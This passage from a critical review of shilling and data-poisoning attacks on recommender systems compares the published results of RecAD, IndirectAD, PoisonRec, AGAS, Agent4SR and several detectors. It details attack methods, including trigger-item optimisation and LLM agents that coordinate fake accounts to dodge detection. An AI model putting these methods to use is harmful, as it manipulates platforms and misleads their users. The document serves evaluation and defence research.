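RecAD was one of several attempts at a common test. *ARLib*, by Ma, Wang and Li, is another open library for poisoning attacks, built for implicit feedback. Cheng and colleagues object that ARLib converts attacks designed for star ratings into clicks, which may put those attacks at a disadvantage. They also criticise RecAD for concentrating on ratings. The example on RecAD's code page uses ratings for the attacker and implicit feedback for the victim, so part of what an attacker computes may never reach the recommender.

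Cheng and colleagues built a third library, ShillingREC, which handles both kinds of data. In 2024 they used it to test four attacks on four recommenders, with the share of fake users set at 20%, far above the level in most studies. The table shows HR@50 for randomly chosen targets with implicit feedback.

| Data | Victim | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | AUSH | AIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
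| MovieLens 1M | Matrix factorisation | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 44.6% | 0.6% |
| MovieLens 1M | NeuMF | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| MovieLens 1M | LightGCN | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| MovieLens 1M | SGL | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| CiaoDVD | Matrix factorisation | 0.2% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| CiaoDVD | NeuMF | 2.2% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 73.8% |
| CiaoDVD | LightGCN | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 69.1% |
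| CiaoDVD | SGL | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 41.3% |

AUSH reached 45% of MovieLens users on matrix factorisation, but on LightGCN it left its targets slightly worse off than before the attack. AIA did far better than AUSH on two of the CiaoDVD victim models and worse on the other two. Cheng and colleagues conclude that learned attacks outperform heuristic ones, and in most rows of their results at least one learned attack does. On NeuMF with CiaoDVD, however, random clicks matched AUSH in the top 50, and in the top ten the bandwagon attack reached 96% of users, compared with 63% for AIA and none for AUSH.

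The attacks by Qiao and colleagues (2025) on Douban and by Xie and colleagues (2026) on MovieLens 1M beat random profiles against every victim model.

### What the detectors caught

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested six detectors on five of the attacks. The table gives the range across attacks for the first four detectors and separate figures for the other two, which need no labelled examples.

| Detector | Attack | Precision | Recall |
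|---|---|---|---|
| DegreeSAD (supervised) | all five | 72% | 63% |
| CoDetector (supervised) | all five | 80–84% | 84–86% |
| BayesDetector (supervised) | all five | 90–92% | 90–91% |
| SemiSAD (semi-supervised) | all five | 0% | 0% |
| PCASelectUsers | AIA | 10% | 3% |
| PCASelectUsers | Leg-UP, WGAN | 17% | 6% |
| PCASelectUsers | Random, segment | 0% | 0% |
| FAP | AIA | 53% | 18% |
| FAP | Leg-UP, WGAN | 100% | 33–34% |

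The table omits FAP's results for the random and segment attacks because the published figures contradict one another. For example, the paper reports 92% precision and 65% recall for the random attack, which give an F1 score (a combination of the two) of about 0.76, but it lists the score as 0.967.

The supervised detectors faced an easier mixture of users than PCASelectUsers and FAP did, which helps explain why BayesDetector looks like the clear winner. In the AIA test, BayesDetector caught 91% of the fake users and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the real ones. Those rates give a precision of about 91% only if there are roughly 64 fake users for every 100 real ones. The figures for PCASelectUsers and FAP imply about five per 100. At that share, with the same error rates, only 46% of the accounts BayesDetector flagged would be fake.

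On MovieLens 1M, Leg-UP had the highest HR@10 of any attack before PCASelectUsers filtered the data and the lowest afterwards. Wang, Ye and colleagues suspect that its complicated training goal makes it fragile, and they attribute its uneven results elsewhere to the difficulty of training three models together. But PCASelectUsers caught only 6% of Leg-UP's fake users. With about 300 fake users among 5,950 real ones, it would have removed some 17 fake accounts and over 80 genuine ones. Before filtering, the best and worst attacks differed by less than 0.8 percentage points, or about 46 users, so chance and the loss of real data may explain the reversal as much as successful detection does.

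Filtering also reduced the bandwagon attack's effect, but it moved up the targets of the average and WGAN attacks. Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest that the fake users in these two attacks escaped detection, which would explain an unchanged result but not an improvement. A simpler explanation may be that these attacks had harmed their targets most, so removing even a few fake profiles helped. Either way, an operator can't judge a filter by precision and recall alone, and the paper recommends also measuring the target's exposure after filtering.

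### The five points

- Knowledge: access to all the data for the heuristic attacks and WGAN; 20% of the data and no access to the victim model for AIA, AUSH and Leg-UP.
- Accounts and ratings: not stated for RecAD's main results; about five fake users per 100 real ones in the tests of unsupervised detectors. The later comparisons used 1%, 3% and 20%.
- Computation: seconds for heuristic profiles; hours on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor for AIA on Gowalla and Yelp in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and more memory than that processor has on MIND.
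- Effect: on Yelp, an HR@50 of 1.5% to 2.6% for the heuristic attacks and 4.65% for AIA, against 3.75% without an attack. On Amazon games, up to 6.75% for the heuristic attacks and 43.9% for AUSH, from 0.03%.
- Detection: recall of 63% to 91% for supervised detectors, on data with an unusually large share of fake users. PCASelectUsers found at most 6% of the fake users and FAP about a third of those from Leg-UP and WGAN.

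## IndirectAD: promotion with very few fake accounts, 2025

Most of the tests described so far used fake accounts equal to at least 1% of the real users. Critics doubt that anyone could create and run that many accounts on a large site. Mao and colleagues published IndirectAD in November 2025 to answer this objection. They limit the attacker to 0.1% of the user base, and to 0.05% in the harder tests. On a site with a million users, that is still 1,000 or 500 accounts.

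### Did earlier attacks need 1%?

Mao and colleagues write that earlier attackers typically had to control more than 1% of users to change recommendations noticeably. That figure partly reflects how many fake accounts researchers chose to use. Tang and colleagues, whose attack is the baseline for IndirectAD, used exactly 1% in all their tests on real data, so they did not look for the smallest share that would work.

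Other papers tested smaller shares of fake users, with mixed results. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* reports that, in full-knowledge tests, 0.5% fake users (44 accounts) raised HR@10 on the Amazon music data from 0.2% to 15.2%, and 58 accounts raised it to 22.6% on Yelp. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* gives more support to the objection. On MovieLens 100K, the hit ratio was 1.51% with 5% fake users but only 0.34% with 0.5%, which means that the film was recommended to about three of the 943 users.

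The most extreme counterexample uses one fake account. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* describes an attacker who knows the ratings and builds a single profile of at most 50 items, mainly ones that share users with the target. On data for 2,928 buyers of car products, this profile gave the targets an HR@50 of 21.3% on a matrix factorisation model, compared with 1.9% for one random profile. However, the paper does not report hit ratios without an attack or explain why a single profile works so well. The result undermines the idea of a fixed 1% threshold, but it is surprising enough to need replication, and Mao and colleagues do not discuss it.

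### Promoting one item through another

IndirectAD borrows an idea from Trojan attacks on image classifiers. An attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained classifier then assigns that label to any image with the pattern. In IndirectAD, the trigger is a second item that the intended audience would readily accept. In Mao and colleagues' example, the trigger is a headband that a shopper might like, and the promoted item is a political cap that the same shopper would not look for.

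The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker trains a substitute model, here matrix factorisation, on part of the data.
2. The attacker tests every candidate trigger $i$ with one trial update on a single batch of data, and measures how far the adversarial loss falls:

$$\Delta\mathcal L(i)=\mathcal L(\theta,\mathcal D)-\mathcal L(\mathrm{Update}(\theta,i),\mathcal D)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal D$ for the data. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.

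3. The attacker fills the fake profiles with random items and adds both the trigger and the target to every profile.
4. The attacker adjusts the profiles by gradient descent to reduce a weighted loss:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{trigger}}$$

The loss has one part for each of the two items, and each part is small when the model ranks its item high. Mao and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.5 throughout, which gives the two items equal weight. The attacker retrains the substitute model for every update and puts the pair back into any profile that has lost it.

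Pairing the target with the trigger can help because it moves the target's embedding towards the trigger's. Suppose a reader's embedding is (2, 0), the trigger's is (1.5, 0) and the target's is (0, 1). The trigger scores 3 for this reader and the target scores 0. Fake users who chose both items get embeddings between the two, and training pulls the target's embedding towards theirs. If the target moves to (0.8, 1), its score rises to 1.6, which is still below the trigger's but may be high enough to reach the top 20.

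The segment attack of 2005 also tied its target to items that a particular group loved, but IndirectAD computes which item to use as the trigger and promotes that item too. The formula for choosing the trigger does not include the target, so it selects an item that is easy to promote but may be hard to connect with the target.

### Twelve readers

The tests used two Amazon datasets (books and art supplies), data from the games platform Steam, and MovieLens 1M. Mao and colleagues computed the profiles on half of each dataset and trained the victim on all of it, to imitate a site that has gained data since the attacker collected a copy. The table gives HR@20, with ranges across the three victim models for Steam and MovieLens. It gives both unattacked figures where they differed between the tests at 0.1% and 0.05%.

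| Data and victim | No attack | Tang and colleagues, 0.1% | IndirectAD, 0.1% | Tang and colleagues, 0.05% | IndirectAD, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, matrix factorisation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.14% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| Books, item autoencoder | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.76% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| Books, user autoencoder | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.76% | 0.00% | 0.48% |
| Arts, matrix factorisation | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
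| Arts, item autoencoder | 0.01%, 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Arts, user autoencoder | 0.05%, 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.78% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Steam, three victims | 0.00% | 0.00–0.12% | 0.83–0.94% | 0.00–0.12% | 0.12–0.83% |
| MovieLens 1M, three victims | 5.36–7.04% | 5.36–6.41% | 6.20–6.72% | 5.36–6.72% | 5.99–7.25% |

IndirectAD consistently beat the baseline, and the substitute's profiles also worked on the two autoencoders, but the percentages represent very few people. Every Books figure is a whole multiple of 0.0952%, or one in 1,050, so the results are consistent with a test group of 1,050 users. In a group that size, 12 users would have seen the target after an attack with 10 fake accounts, and four after an attack with five. The eightfold advantage the paper reports over the baseline at 0.1% would be a difference between eight users and one.

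These 1,050 users were also a favourable target. Mao and colleagues had sorted users into ten clusters by their past choices and aimed the attack at one cluster, where a single trigger can appeal to many people. When they aimed at a random third of all users, the hit ratio at 0.1% fell to between 0.28% and 0.50%. At 0.05%, it was 0.33% on the user autoencoder but only 0.01% on matrix factorisation, or about one user in 8,500.

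If those rates held on a site with a million users, 1,000 fake accounts would put the book on the lists of between 900 and 1,700 of the 333,000 people targeted, or roughly one or two people per fake account. Five hundred accounts would reach between about 40 and 1,100 people, depending on the victim model. In the full-knowledge test on Amazon music, with shorter lists, 0.5% fake users reached about 30 people per account. IndirectAD therefore lowers the number of accounts needed to have an effect, but it does not match the effect of a 1% attack with a tenth as many accounts.

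On MovieLens, IndirectAD's effect is close to noise. The largest gain, on matrix factorisation with 0.1% fake users, was about one percentage point, from a starting hit ratio of 5.4%. Without any attack, the user autoencoder's hit ratio differed by 0.63 points between the two tests (6.41% and 7.04%). All three of IndirectAD's hit ratios with 0.1% fake users were below that 7.04%.

The main results give one number per condition, with no measure of spread across repeated runs, so they do not show how much of each gain is due to chance. A separate comparison of list lengths gives matrix factorisation without an attack an HR@10 of 0.0055% and an HR@20 of zero. A single set of lists cannot produce both figures, because anything in the top 10 is also in the top 20, which suggests that the figures do not all come from the same runs. Twelve hits against none is still probably a real effect, as is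 the similar pattern on Steam, but the item autoencoder's one hit against none on Books at 0.05% could easily be due to chance variation in training.

### Unpopular targets gain least

Mao and colleagues also varied the target's popularity, using the Books data and random users. Their default targets were already popular, falling between the 75th and 95th percentiles of clicks. With 0.1% fake users, these books gained between 0.28 and 0.47 percentage points. Books in the top 5% started higher and gained between 0.17 and 0.39 points.

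Targets in the less popular half of the catalogue, and those just above the middle, reached only 0.07% to 0.15%. With 0.05% fake users, they reached at most 0.06%. Tang and colleagues had also found it hard to lift obscure venues into the top 50. IndirectAD is therefore least useful to sellers of unknown products, who have the most to gain from a shilling attack.

The target reaches more users when recommendation lists are longer. With 0.1% fake users, it appeared in the top 50 for between 0.68% and 0.81% of the random users, compared with 0.17% to 0.19% for the top ten. Mao and colleagues call their hit ratio of about 1% modest and note the strict limit of 20 places. They also suggest that the effect may grow over time, since a real customer who buys the trigger item may then receive a recommendation for the target. Their experiments train the victim recommender once and do not measure this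 growth.

### How much does the computed trigger add?

The attacker can choose a trigger with less computation by comparing item popularity. They rank all items by popularity within the target group and again among everyone else, then pick the item whose rank improves most within the group. On Books, with 0.1% fake users, triggers chosen this way gave hit ratios of 0.53%, 0.50% and 0.26% on matrix factorisation, the item autoencoder and the user autoencoder, compared with 1.14%, 0.76% and 0.76% for the computed triggers.

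The comparison may be uneven, which would weaken the evidence that the extra computation helps. A hit ratio of 0.53% is not a whole multiple of one in 1,050, so it cannot come from a single test on the same group. If the popularity figures came from random users, the simple trigger would have done better than the computed one on two of the three models. Either way, the simple trigger beat Tang and colleagues' attack, so much of the benefit seems to come from pairing the target with an attractive item.

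The main tests do not compare IndirectAD with a segment or bandwagon attack that uses the same few accounts and no trained model. The results therefore show only that IndirectAD is better than one optimised attack limited to a tenth or less of that attack's original budget, not that an attack this small needs optimisation.

### Few accounts to find

To test whether IndirectAD could be detected, Mao and colleagues used "Catch the Black Sheep", a 2015 method that starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads suspicion through the network of users and items. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The detector never scored above 0.22, where guessing would give 0.5. They conclude that IndirectAD is difficult to detect.

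An AUC of 0.22 is well below chance, so the detector usually rated fake users as *less* suspicious than real ones. A defender who noticed this could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of 0.78. The detector failed in this test when used as designed, but its scores still partly separate fake profiles from real ones.

The pairing could also help reveal the fake profiles, because they all contain both the trigger and the target, which few real customers may have chosen together. An attacker could put the pair in only some of the profiles, but with five accounts, each profile without it removes a fifth of the link between the two items.

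Using so few fake accounts does protect the attacker in one way, because a detector's false alarms can outnumber the fake accounts it catches. Suppose a site has 10,000 real users and 10 fake ones, and a detector catches all 10 fakes but also flags 1% of the real users. It flags 110 accounts, and only about 9% of them are fake.

### What replaced the accounts

An attacker who uses IndirectAD needs fewer fake accounts, but also needs individual users' histories and a trained model. In the experiments, the attacker had access to half of each dataset. Mao and colleagues consider such access realistic because Amazon and Steam data are publicly available.

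The attack also takes considerable computation to produce a handful of profiles. The attacker updates the fake data 50 times and trains the substitute for 100 rounds before each update, or 5,000 rounds in all. Choosing the trigger adds one trial update for every candidate item, so this step takes longer with a larger catalogue. Tang and colleagues' attack needs the same kind of data and repeated training but achieved almost nothing with so few accounts, so IndirectAD's better result came from what the attacker optimised.

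### The five points

- Knowledge: half of the data in the tests, with individual histories; no access to the victim's algorithm or parameters.
- Accounts and ratings: an injection ratio of 0.1% or 0.05%, which meant 10 or 5 accounts on Books. Each profile contains the trigger, the target and other items chosen by optimisation.
- Computation: 50 updates of the fake profiles with 100 training rounds each, plus a trial update for every candidate trigger.
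- Effect: on Books with matrix factorisation, an HR@20 of 1.14% with 10 accounts and 0.38% with 5, from zero, within one cluster of similar users. For random users, the figures were 0.40% and 0.01%. On MovieLens 1M, the largest gain was about one point.
- Detection: an AUC of at most 0.22 for one detector, which is below chance and so does not prove that the profiles are hidden. The paper reports no precision or recall for this test.

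## Attacks steered by feedback: reinforcement learning and language-model agents, 2020 to 2026

IndirectAD's attacker tests fake profiles on a substitute model, which requires a large share of the site's data. Other attackers experiment on the real site by adding some fake users, checking what the recommender then shows to accounts they control, and adjusting the next batch. In principle, they don't need access to the ratings or the model, but they see no result until the recommender has been updated with the fake data.

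### Learning from rewards

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) is an early version of this approach. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. It describes the attack as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and rewards. In such attacks, the state is typically the list of items a fake user has clicked so far, the action is the next click, and the reward measures how often the target item then appears in recommendations.

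A large catalogue has too many items for the program to compare at every click, so Song and colleagues arrange them as the leaves of a binary tree. With 100,000 items, the program can reach any one of them in 17 left-or-right choices. They tested the attack on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets, and reported good results with very limited knowledge of the target system.

*Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020) and *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022) describe related attacks that use the target item's hit ratio as the reward, measured only on accounts the attacker can observe. In the 2022 attack, the reward is zero until a profile is complete, so the program has to learn which of its many clicks helped.

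The reward is also a poor signal when the attack is weak. If the target appears on 1% of all lists and the attacker watches 50 typical accounts, there is about a 60% chance that none of them shows the target, so most trials would look like complete failures. This may be one reason for the low data efficiency and unstable learning that Cheng and colleagues list as weaknesses of reinforcement-learning attacks.

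### What each trial costs

Researchers can retrain a recommender whenever they like and restore the clean data before the next trial, but an attacker on a live site can do neither. If an attack program needed 1,000 trials and the site retrained every night, learning would take almost three years. Fake ratings from failed trials would stay in the data and real users' behaviour would change, so the attacker could not easily tell what had moved the target item.

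*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) lists the resources needed for training and restricted access to real recommenders among the obstacles. Its attack learns on a simulated recommender and estimates the effect of fake data without waiting for retraining, but the attacker again needs data to build the simulator. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues consider relying on periodic feedback impractical for most recommenders.

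### A coordinator and its workers

*AGAS*, the attack in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, uses large language models instead of a program that has to learn from scratch. One model, the Coordinator, directs a group of fake users. A worker model with its own memory runs each of them. Every round, the Coordinator gives each worker one of four roles:

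- a Profiler rates ordinary items to find out how the site responds;
- a Camouflageur rates ordinary items to make the account look genuine;
- a Sniper promotes the target;
- an Inactive worker does nothing.

After each round, the Coordinator receives the target's average rank in the lists shown to workers that have not rated it, any signs that the site is discarding ratings, and a measure of how suspicious each account looks. If the target stops rising or the site seems to be filtering ratings, the Coordinator can slow the attack, rest some accounts or change their roles.

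AGAS also uses the first rounds to test what kind of recommender the site uses. If direct ratings improve the target's rank, AGAS treats the recommender as embedding-based. Otherwise it assumes the recommender is graph-based and has the Snipers rate items that link the target to real users.

### How much inside knowledge AGAS uses

AGAS is a grey-box attack by the usual definitions, although the paper calls it black-box. The attacker has no access to the model's parameters, gradients or training procedure, but the algorithm takes the complete matrix of clean ratings as an input. It treats a worker as riskier if a fake rating differs by more than one point from a typical value for the item. To find linking items, it counts how often the target's real raters have rated each candidate, which requires individual rating histories.

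The feedback is also more detailed than most sites provide. On a site that shows 50 recommendations, the Coordinator would get no sign that an unpopular film had risen from 1,500th place to 800th.

The claim that AGAS needs no training is true only in the sense that it does not train a model of its own. The victim model still has to be trained on the fake ratings between rounds. In a matrix factorisation model, for example, the target item's embedding does not change until the next training run, however many fake users rate the item. The paper's cost formula counts language-model calls and queries to the victim but omits these updates.

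The standard attack has 18 rounds, so it would take 18 days if the site updated its model every night and about four months if it updated weekly. The researchers do make the attack realistically harder in one way, by training the victim models from scratch afterward, so the profiles have to work on a fresh model.

### Three times the reach in one table, a fifth more in another

The paper uses six datasets and eleven recommenders. The table gives HR@10, averaged over five runs, for unpopular targets on some of the embedding-based victims. GMF is a neural form of matrix factorisation. AgentSA uses one language-model agent for each fake user, without a coordinator. AgentAttack uses a language model to choose among profiles that other attacks generated.

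| Attack | MovieLens 100K, BPR | MovieLens 1M, GMF | Amazon, BPR | Netflix, BPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Random | 0.41% | 0.24% | 0.12% | 0.18% |
| Bandwagon | 0.62% | 0.34% | 0.20% | 0.27% |
| AUSH | 1.06% | 0.65% | 0.33% | 0.42% |
| Gradient, 2016 | 1.15% | 0.84% | 0.43% | 0.55% |
| PoisonRec | 1.34% | 0.76% | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| AgentSA | 1.27% | 0.82% | 0.56% | 0.63% |
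| AgentAttack | 1.36% | 0.88% | 0.57% | 0.61% |
| AGAS | 4.00% | 2.26% | 1.61% | 1.82% |

AGAS reached between 2.5 and 3 times as many users as the best rival in each column. If the hit ratio on MovieLens 100K covers all 943 users, AGAS reached about 38 people and the best rival about 13. The simple rules came last throughout, consistent with the hypothesis. PoisonRec beat AUSH in all ten tests on embedding-based victims, but it beat the full-knowledge gradient attack in only four. The paper does not test GOAT.

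Every attack in a given test had the same number of fake users, but the paper does not state that number for its main results. In a separate test, AGAS's hit ratio rose steadily as the share of fake users increased from 0.5% to 3%.

AGAS had a much smaller lead when all three agent attacks used the same language model. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS achieved 4.15%, AgentAttack 3.52% and AgentSA 3.44%. With the small model Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 2.24%, 1.86% and 1.78%. AGAS's lead over AgentAttack was about 20% with either model, compared with almost 200% in the first column above.

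The paper does not name the dataset or victim for this second comparison, or the language model behind its main results, so the gap is hard to explain. AGAS performed best in both comparisons, but the second suggests a much smaller benefit from coordination than the main table does. The choice of language model made a larger difference. AGAS reached almost twice as many users with Claude Opus 4.5 as with Gemma.

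### Twenty-four minutes, plus the wait

AGAS took about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for, to get a target into the top ten. AgentAttack needed millions of tokens. The paper gives no dollar cost, but at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, AGAS would cost less than a dollar. Xie and colleagues' attack trains a model but took about eight minutes on MovieLens 1M, so attacks that train a model are not always slower.

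The token count would probably be much higher on a large site. A 1% attack on MovieLens 1M uses about 60 fake users. If all of them acted in all 18 rounds, the attack would make 1,080 calls to the worker models. The reported total of 50,000 tokens would then allow fewer than 50 per call, which is very few for a list of items, a record of past actions and a reply. The reported figure therefore probably comes from attacks with few workers or few active rounds.

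### Detectors that did worse than chance

The researchers tested AGAS, PoisonRec, AgentSA and AgentAttack against five detectors, two of which look for groups of similar accounts. On MovieLens 100K, the detectors found 62% to 92% of the fake users from the other three attacks, but only 30% to 35% of those from AGAS. There are no detection results for AUSH.

The detectors' accuracy against AGAS is oddly low, at 36% to 40% on this dataset. Together with the precision and recall, these figures imply that about half the accounts in the test were fake and that the detectors flagged 52% to 59% of the genuine users, a larger share than of the fake ones. Reversing each detector's classifications would have given better results than chance, as with the detector in the IndirectAD test. For the other three attacks, most of the figures imply that only about a third of the accounts were fake, so the comparison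 between attacks may also be unfair.

### Fake users that write reviews

AGAS enters only ratings, while Agent4SR, from *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, also writes reviews. The same ten researchers wrote the paper on AgentSA, which is probably the same attack under a later name.

From the target's title and category, a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the tests) invents a person who would like the product, with an age, an occupation and reviewing habits. This fake user picks from the items the site displays and rates them to suit the invented tastes. Its reviews of these items mention features they share with the target, so a recommender that learns from text may recommend the target to people who like the reviewed items.

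Agent4SR needs no ratings data and no feedback on the target's position. It relies on product information already in the language model, which may explain why it did best on books. The researchers could not reproduce a live site's displays, so they chose the displayed items at random, giving popular items a higher chance of selection.

The attacks added 5% fake users to three Amazon datasets and promoted ten random products. NMF and NeuNMF use only ratings, while the two dual-tower models also use reviews, which they combine with the other data at an early or a late stage. The table gives HR@10 for Agent4SR and for the best simple attack in each case, with or without generated reviews.

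| Victim | Books, simple | Books, Agent4SR | Car products, simple | Car products, Agent4SR | Pet supplies, simple | Pet supplies, Agent4SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 18.86% | 18.91% | 3.20% | 6.18% | 11.60% | 9.34% |
| NeuNMF | 4.38% | 5.48% | 1.42% | 2.25% | 15.75% | 18.85% |
| Dual-tower, early | 0.74% | 1.12% | 0.28% | 0.32% | 2.32% | 2.69% |
| Dual-tower, late | 0.57% | 0.63% | 0.33% | 0.31% | 2.05% | 2.10% |
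| Item drawn at random | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.32% | 1.92% | 1.92% |

Agent4SR won ten of the twelve comparisons, and the best simple attack again varied from case to case. On NMF, the strongest competing attack was always a version of the segment attack, even though the researchers used popular items because they lacked the data to choose a real segment.

On the models that use reviews, where Agent4SR should have an advantage, its results for car products were no better than chance. Its best result relative to chance on these models was a hit ratio of 1.12% for books, or about 39 real users for 172 fake ones. Without the reviews, the hit ratio fell to 0.72%, so the reviews accounted for about 14 of those 39 users.

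The researchers limited each dataset to one year because of the cost of language-model calls, but they do not report how much they spent. Two detectors were worse at identifying Agent4SR's fake users than those of any other attack tested. The experiments used only ratings, so a detector that also uses the reviews might do better.

RAGAN, an attack by Yang and colleagues, also uses a language model to write reviews. It needs more knowledge and computation than Agent4SR because it requires part of the site's data and trains both a substitute recommender and a detector to improve the profiles.

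### A detector for text, links and timing

Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *TH-GNN*, describe a detector for such profiles. It builds a network of users, reviews and items, with a timestamp on every link. A language model converts the texts into lists of numbers, and another component analyzes the time between a user's reviews, because accounts in the same campaign may post in bursts. The detector combines these signals to estimate the probability that an account is fake.

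Tests of the new detector used MovieLens 1M, two Amazon datasets and the review site Yelp, with 0.5%, 1% and 5% fake users. On average across the three ratios, it found between 82.5% and 84.3% of Agent4SR's fake users and wrongly flagged 4.4% of real ones. Its F1 score was about 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a detector that uses only text. On MovieLens with 0.5% fake users, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. On average across five attacks and all datasets, with 1% fake users, the new detector found 89.6% of the fake users, wrongly flagged 4.1% of the real ones and had an F1 score of 0.87.

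These numbers are inconsistent. With 10 fake users for every 1,000 real ones (1%), the detector would catch nine and wrongly flag 41 real users, which gives a precision of 18% and an F1 score of about 0.30. The false-alarm rates also rise by exactly 0.3 percentage points from one attack to the next and are identical on all four datasets. Real experiments on such different data are very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the results need replication.

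The test profiles may also have been easy to spot. Each fake user could rate up to 10% of the catalogue, or about 15,000 books on the larger Amazon dataset, where real users had written nine reviews on average. Swarup and colleagues also credit Agent4SR to a different research team, so their version may differ from the original.

Timing was the most useful clue across all attacks. Without it, the F1 score at 1% fell from 0.87 to 0.82. But attackers choose when to post fake reviews, and in this experiment the researchers chose the dates. AGAS spreads its activity over many rounds and keeps some workers inactive, which could remove the bursts. Swarup and colleagues did not test AGAS, and they recommend further work on attacks designed to avoid timing clues.

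### The five points

- Knowledge: for PoisonRec, the rewards visible to an outsider. For AGAS, recommendation lists and the complete ratings matrix. For Agent4SR, product descriptions and the items the site displays.
- Accounts and ratings: 0.5% to 3% fake users in AGAS's budget test, with no figure for its main results. Agent4SR used 5%, or between 44 and 172 accounts.
- Computation: repeated trials to train PoisonRec. About 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens for AGAS, which also depends on the site to update its model over up to 18 rounds. Neither language-model paper gives a cost in money.
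- Effect: on MovieLens 100K with BPR, an HR@10 of 4.00% for AGAS and 1.34% for PoisonRec, from 0.18%. On Amazon books, Agent4SR reached 18.91% on NMF and at most 1.12% on models that use reviews.
- Detection: recall of 30% to 35% for AGAS on MovieLens 100K, with even more frequent false alarms. TH-GNN's reported recall for Agent4SR is 82.5% to 84.3%, but its published figures are inconsistent.

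## What data and fake accounts cost outside the laboratory

Attack papers usually state what an attack needs as percentages, such as the 20% of the data that RecAD allows its learned attacks, or a 1% share of fake users. On a real site, an attacker would have to request pages, obtain phone numbers, make purchases and wait to get the data and accounts. Few researchers have measured how much of this an attack requires, and fewer still have tried an attack on a live site.

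### Collecting ratings page by page

An outsider would have to build the table of ratings by crawling, which means loading a site's pages automatically and recording the reviews on them. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues simulated this on seven public datasets, from FilmTrust with 1,507 users to Netflix with 480,188. They wanted to know how much a limited crawl reveals and whether an attacker could use it to create working fake profiles.

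In the simulation, each user and each item has one page. An item's page shows everyone who rated it, and a user's page shows everything that person rated. The crawler can visit only a small share of the pages, so it needs a rule for choosing the next one. A breadth-first crawler visits pages in the order it found them. A "backlink" crawler goes to the page with the most links from pages it has already seen. The researchers' variant, backlink++, uses an item's number of reviews, which many sites show in their search results. On a toy network of five users and six items, an ideal crawl would reveal every rating after five pages. Backlink++ took six, backlink seven and breadth-first eight.

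On the small datasets, the two backlink rules almost always covered more than 60% of the data after visiting at most 10% of the pages. They do well because a few popular items and very active users account for a large share of the ratings.

Aiolli and colleagues also measured how well the crawl identified a user's nearest neighbours. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ most similar users according to the full data, and $S'_k$ the set according to the crawled data, the recovered share is

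$$O_k=\frac{|S_k\cap S'_k|}{k}$$

The best crawls recovered up to 65% of a neighbourhood on a mid-size dataset and up to 90% on a small one. Breadth-first crawling did well, although it covered little of the network, because it moves from a user to the items that user rated and then to the other people who rated them, which is where the neighbours are. The recovery figures are averages over only five users or items and depend heavily on the size of the crawl. On MovieLens 1M, crawling 0.1% of the pages (about ten) recovered less than a tenth of a user's neighbourhood.

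### Why the crawled data did not produce a working attack

For the attack, the crawler stopped after 0.5% of the pages. Aiolli and colleagues then built profiles for random, average, bandwagon and profile-copying attacks. They added 5% fake users, each rating 5% of the catalogue, to a nearest-neighbour recommender with $k=40$.

In the results reported in detail, the target's predicted rating rose by about one point, but this seldom put it in the top ten. On FilmTrust, all the attacks worked unless the crawler had chosen its pages at random. On BookCrossing, a sparse dataset with nine times as many items as users, no attack worked. On the larger datasets (Goodreads, MovieLens 20M and Netflix), every attack built from crawled data failed.

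 Aiolli and colleagues conclude that crawling gives a competitor useful knowledge but usually not enough for an effective shilling attack on a large site.

That conclusion is based on very small crawls. Half a percent of the pages is about 18 for FilmTrust, 49 for MovieLens 1M and 2,500 for Netflix. A person could open 49 pages by hand in an hour. The researchers argue that a real attacker would see an even smaller share. This is plausible for a site with hundreds of millions of pages, but the attacker could still collect far more pages in total.

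A shortage of data can't explain all the failures either. The random attack needs only the overall average and spread of the ratings, which a few hundred pages should supply. On BookCrossing, the comparison also included profiles built from the complete data. The simple rules may be too weak for large, sparse catalogues. The study did not test whether an optimised attack could make better use of a crawl.

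In the simulation, a single visit reveals every rating of an item, which makes crawling look too easy. Films in the Netflix data have an average of 5,654 ratings. If a site showed ten reviews at a time, a crawler would need about 565 requests to see all the ratings of an average film.

For a rough estimate of how long it takes to collect 20% of a site's data, suppose the site has a million users and each user's history fits on one page. The attacker then needs 200,000 pages, which takes 2.3 days at one page a second or 23 days at one page every ten seconds. Sites can lengthen this with CAPTCHAs, temporary blocks and permanent bans, which Aiolli and colleagues list as common defences.

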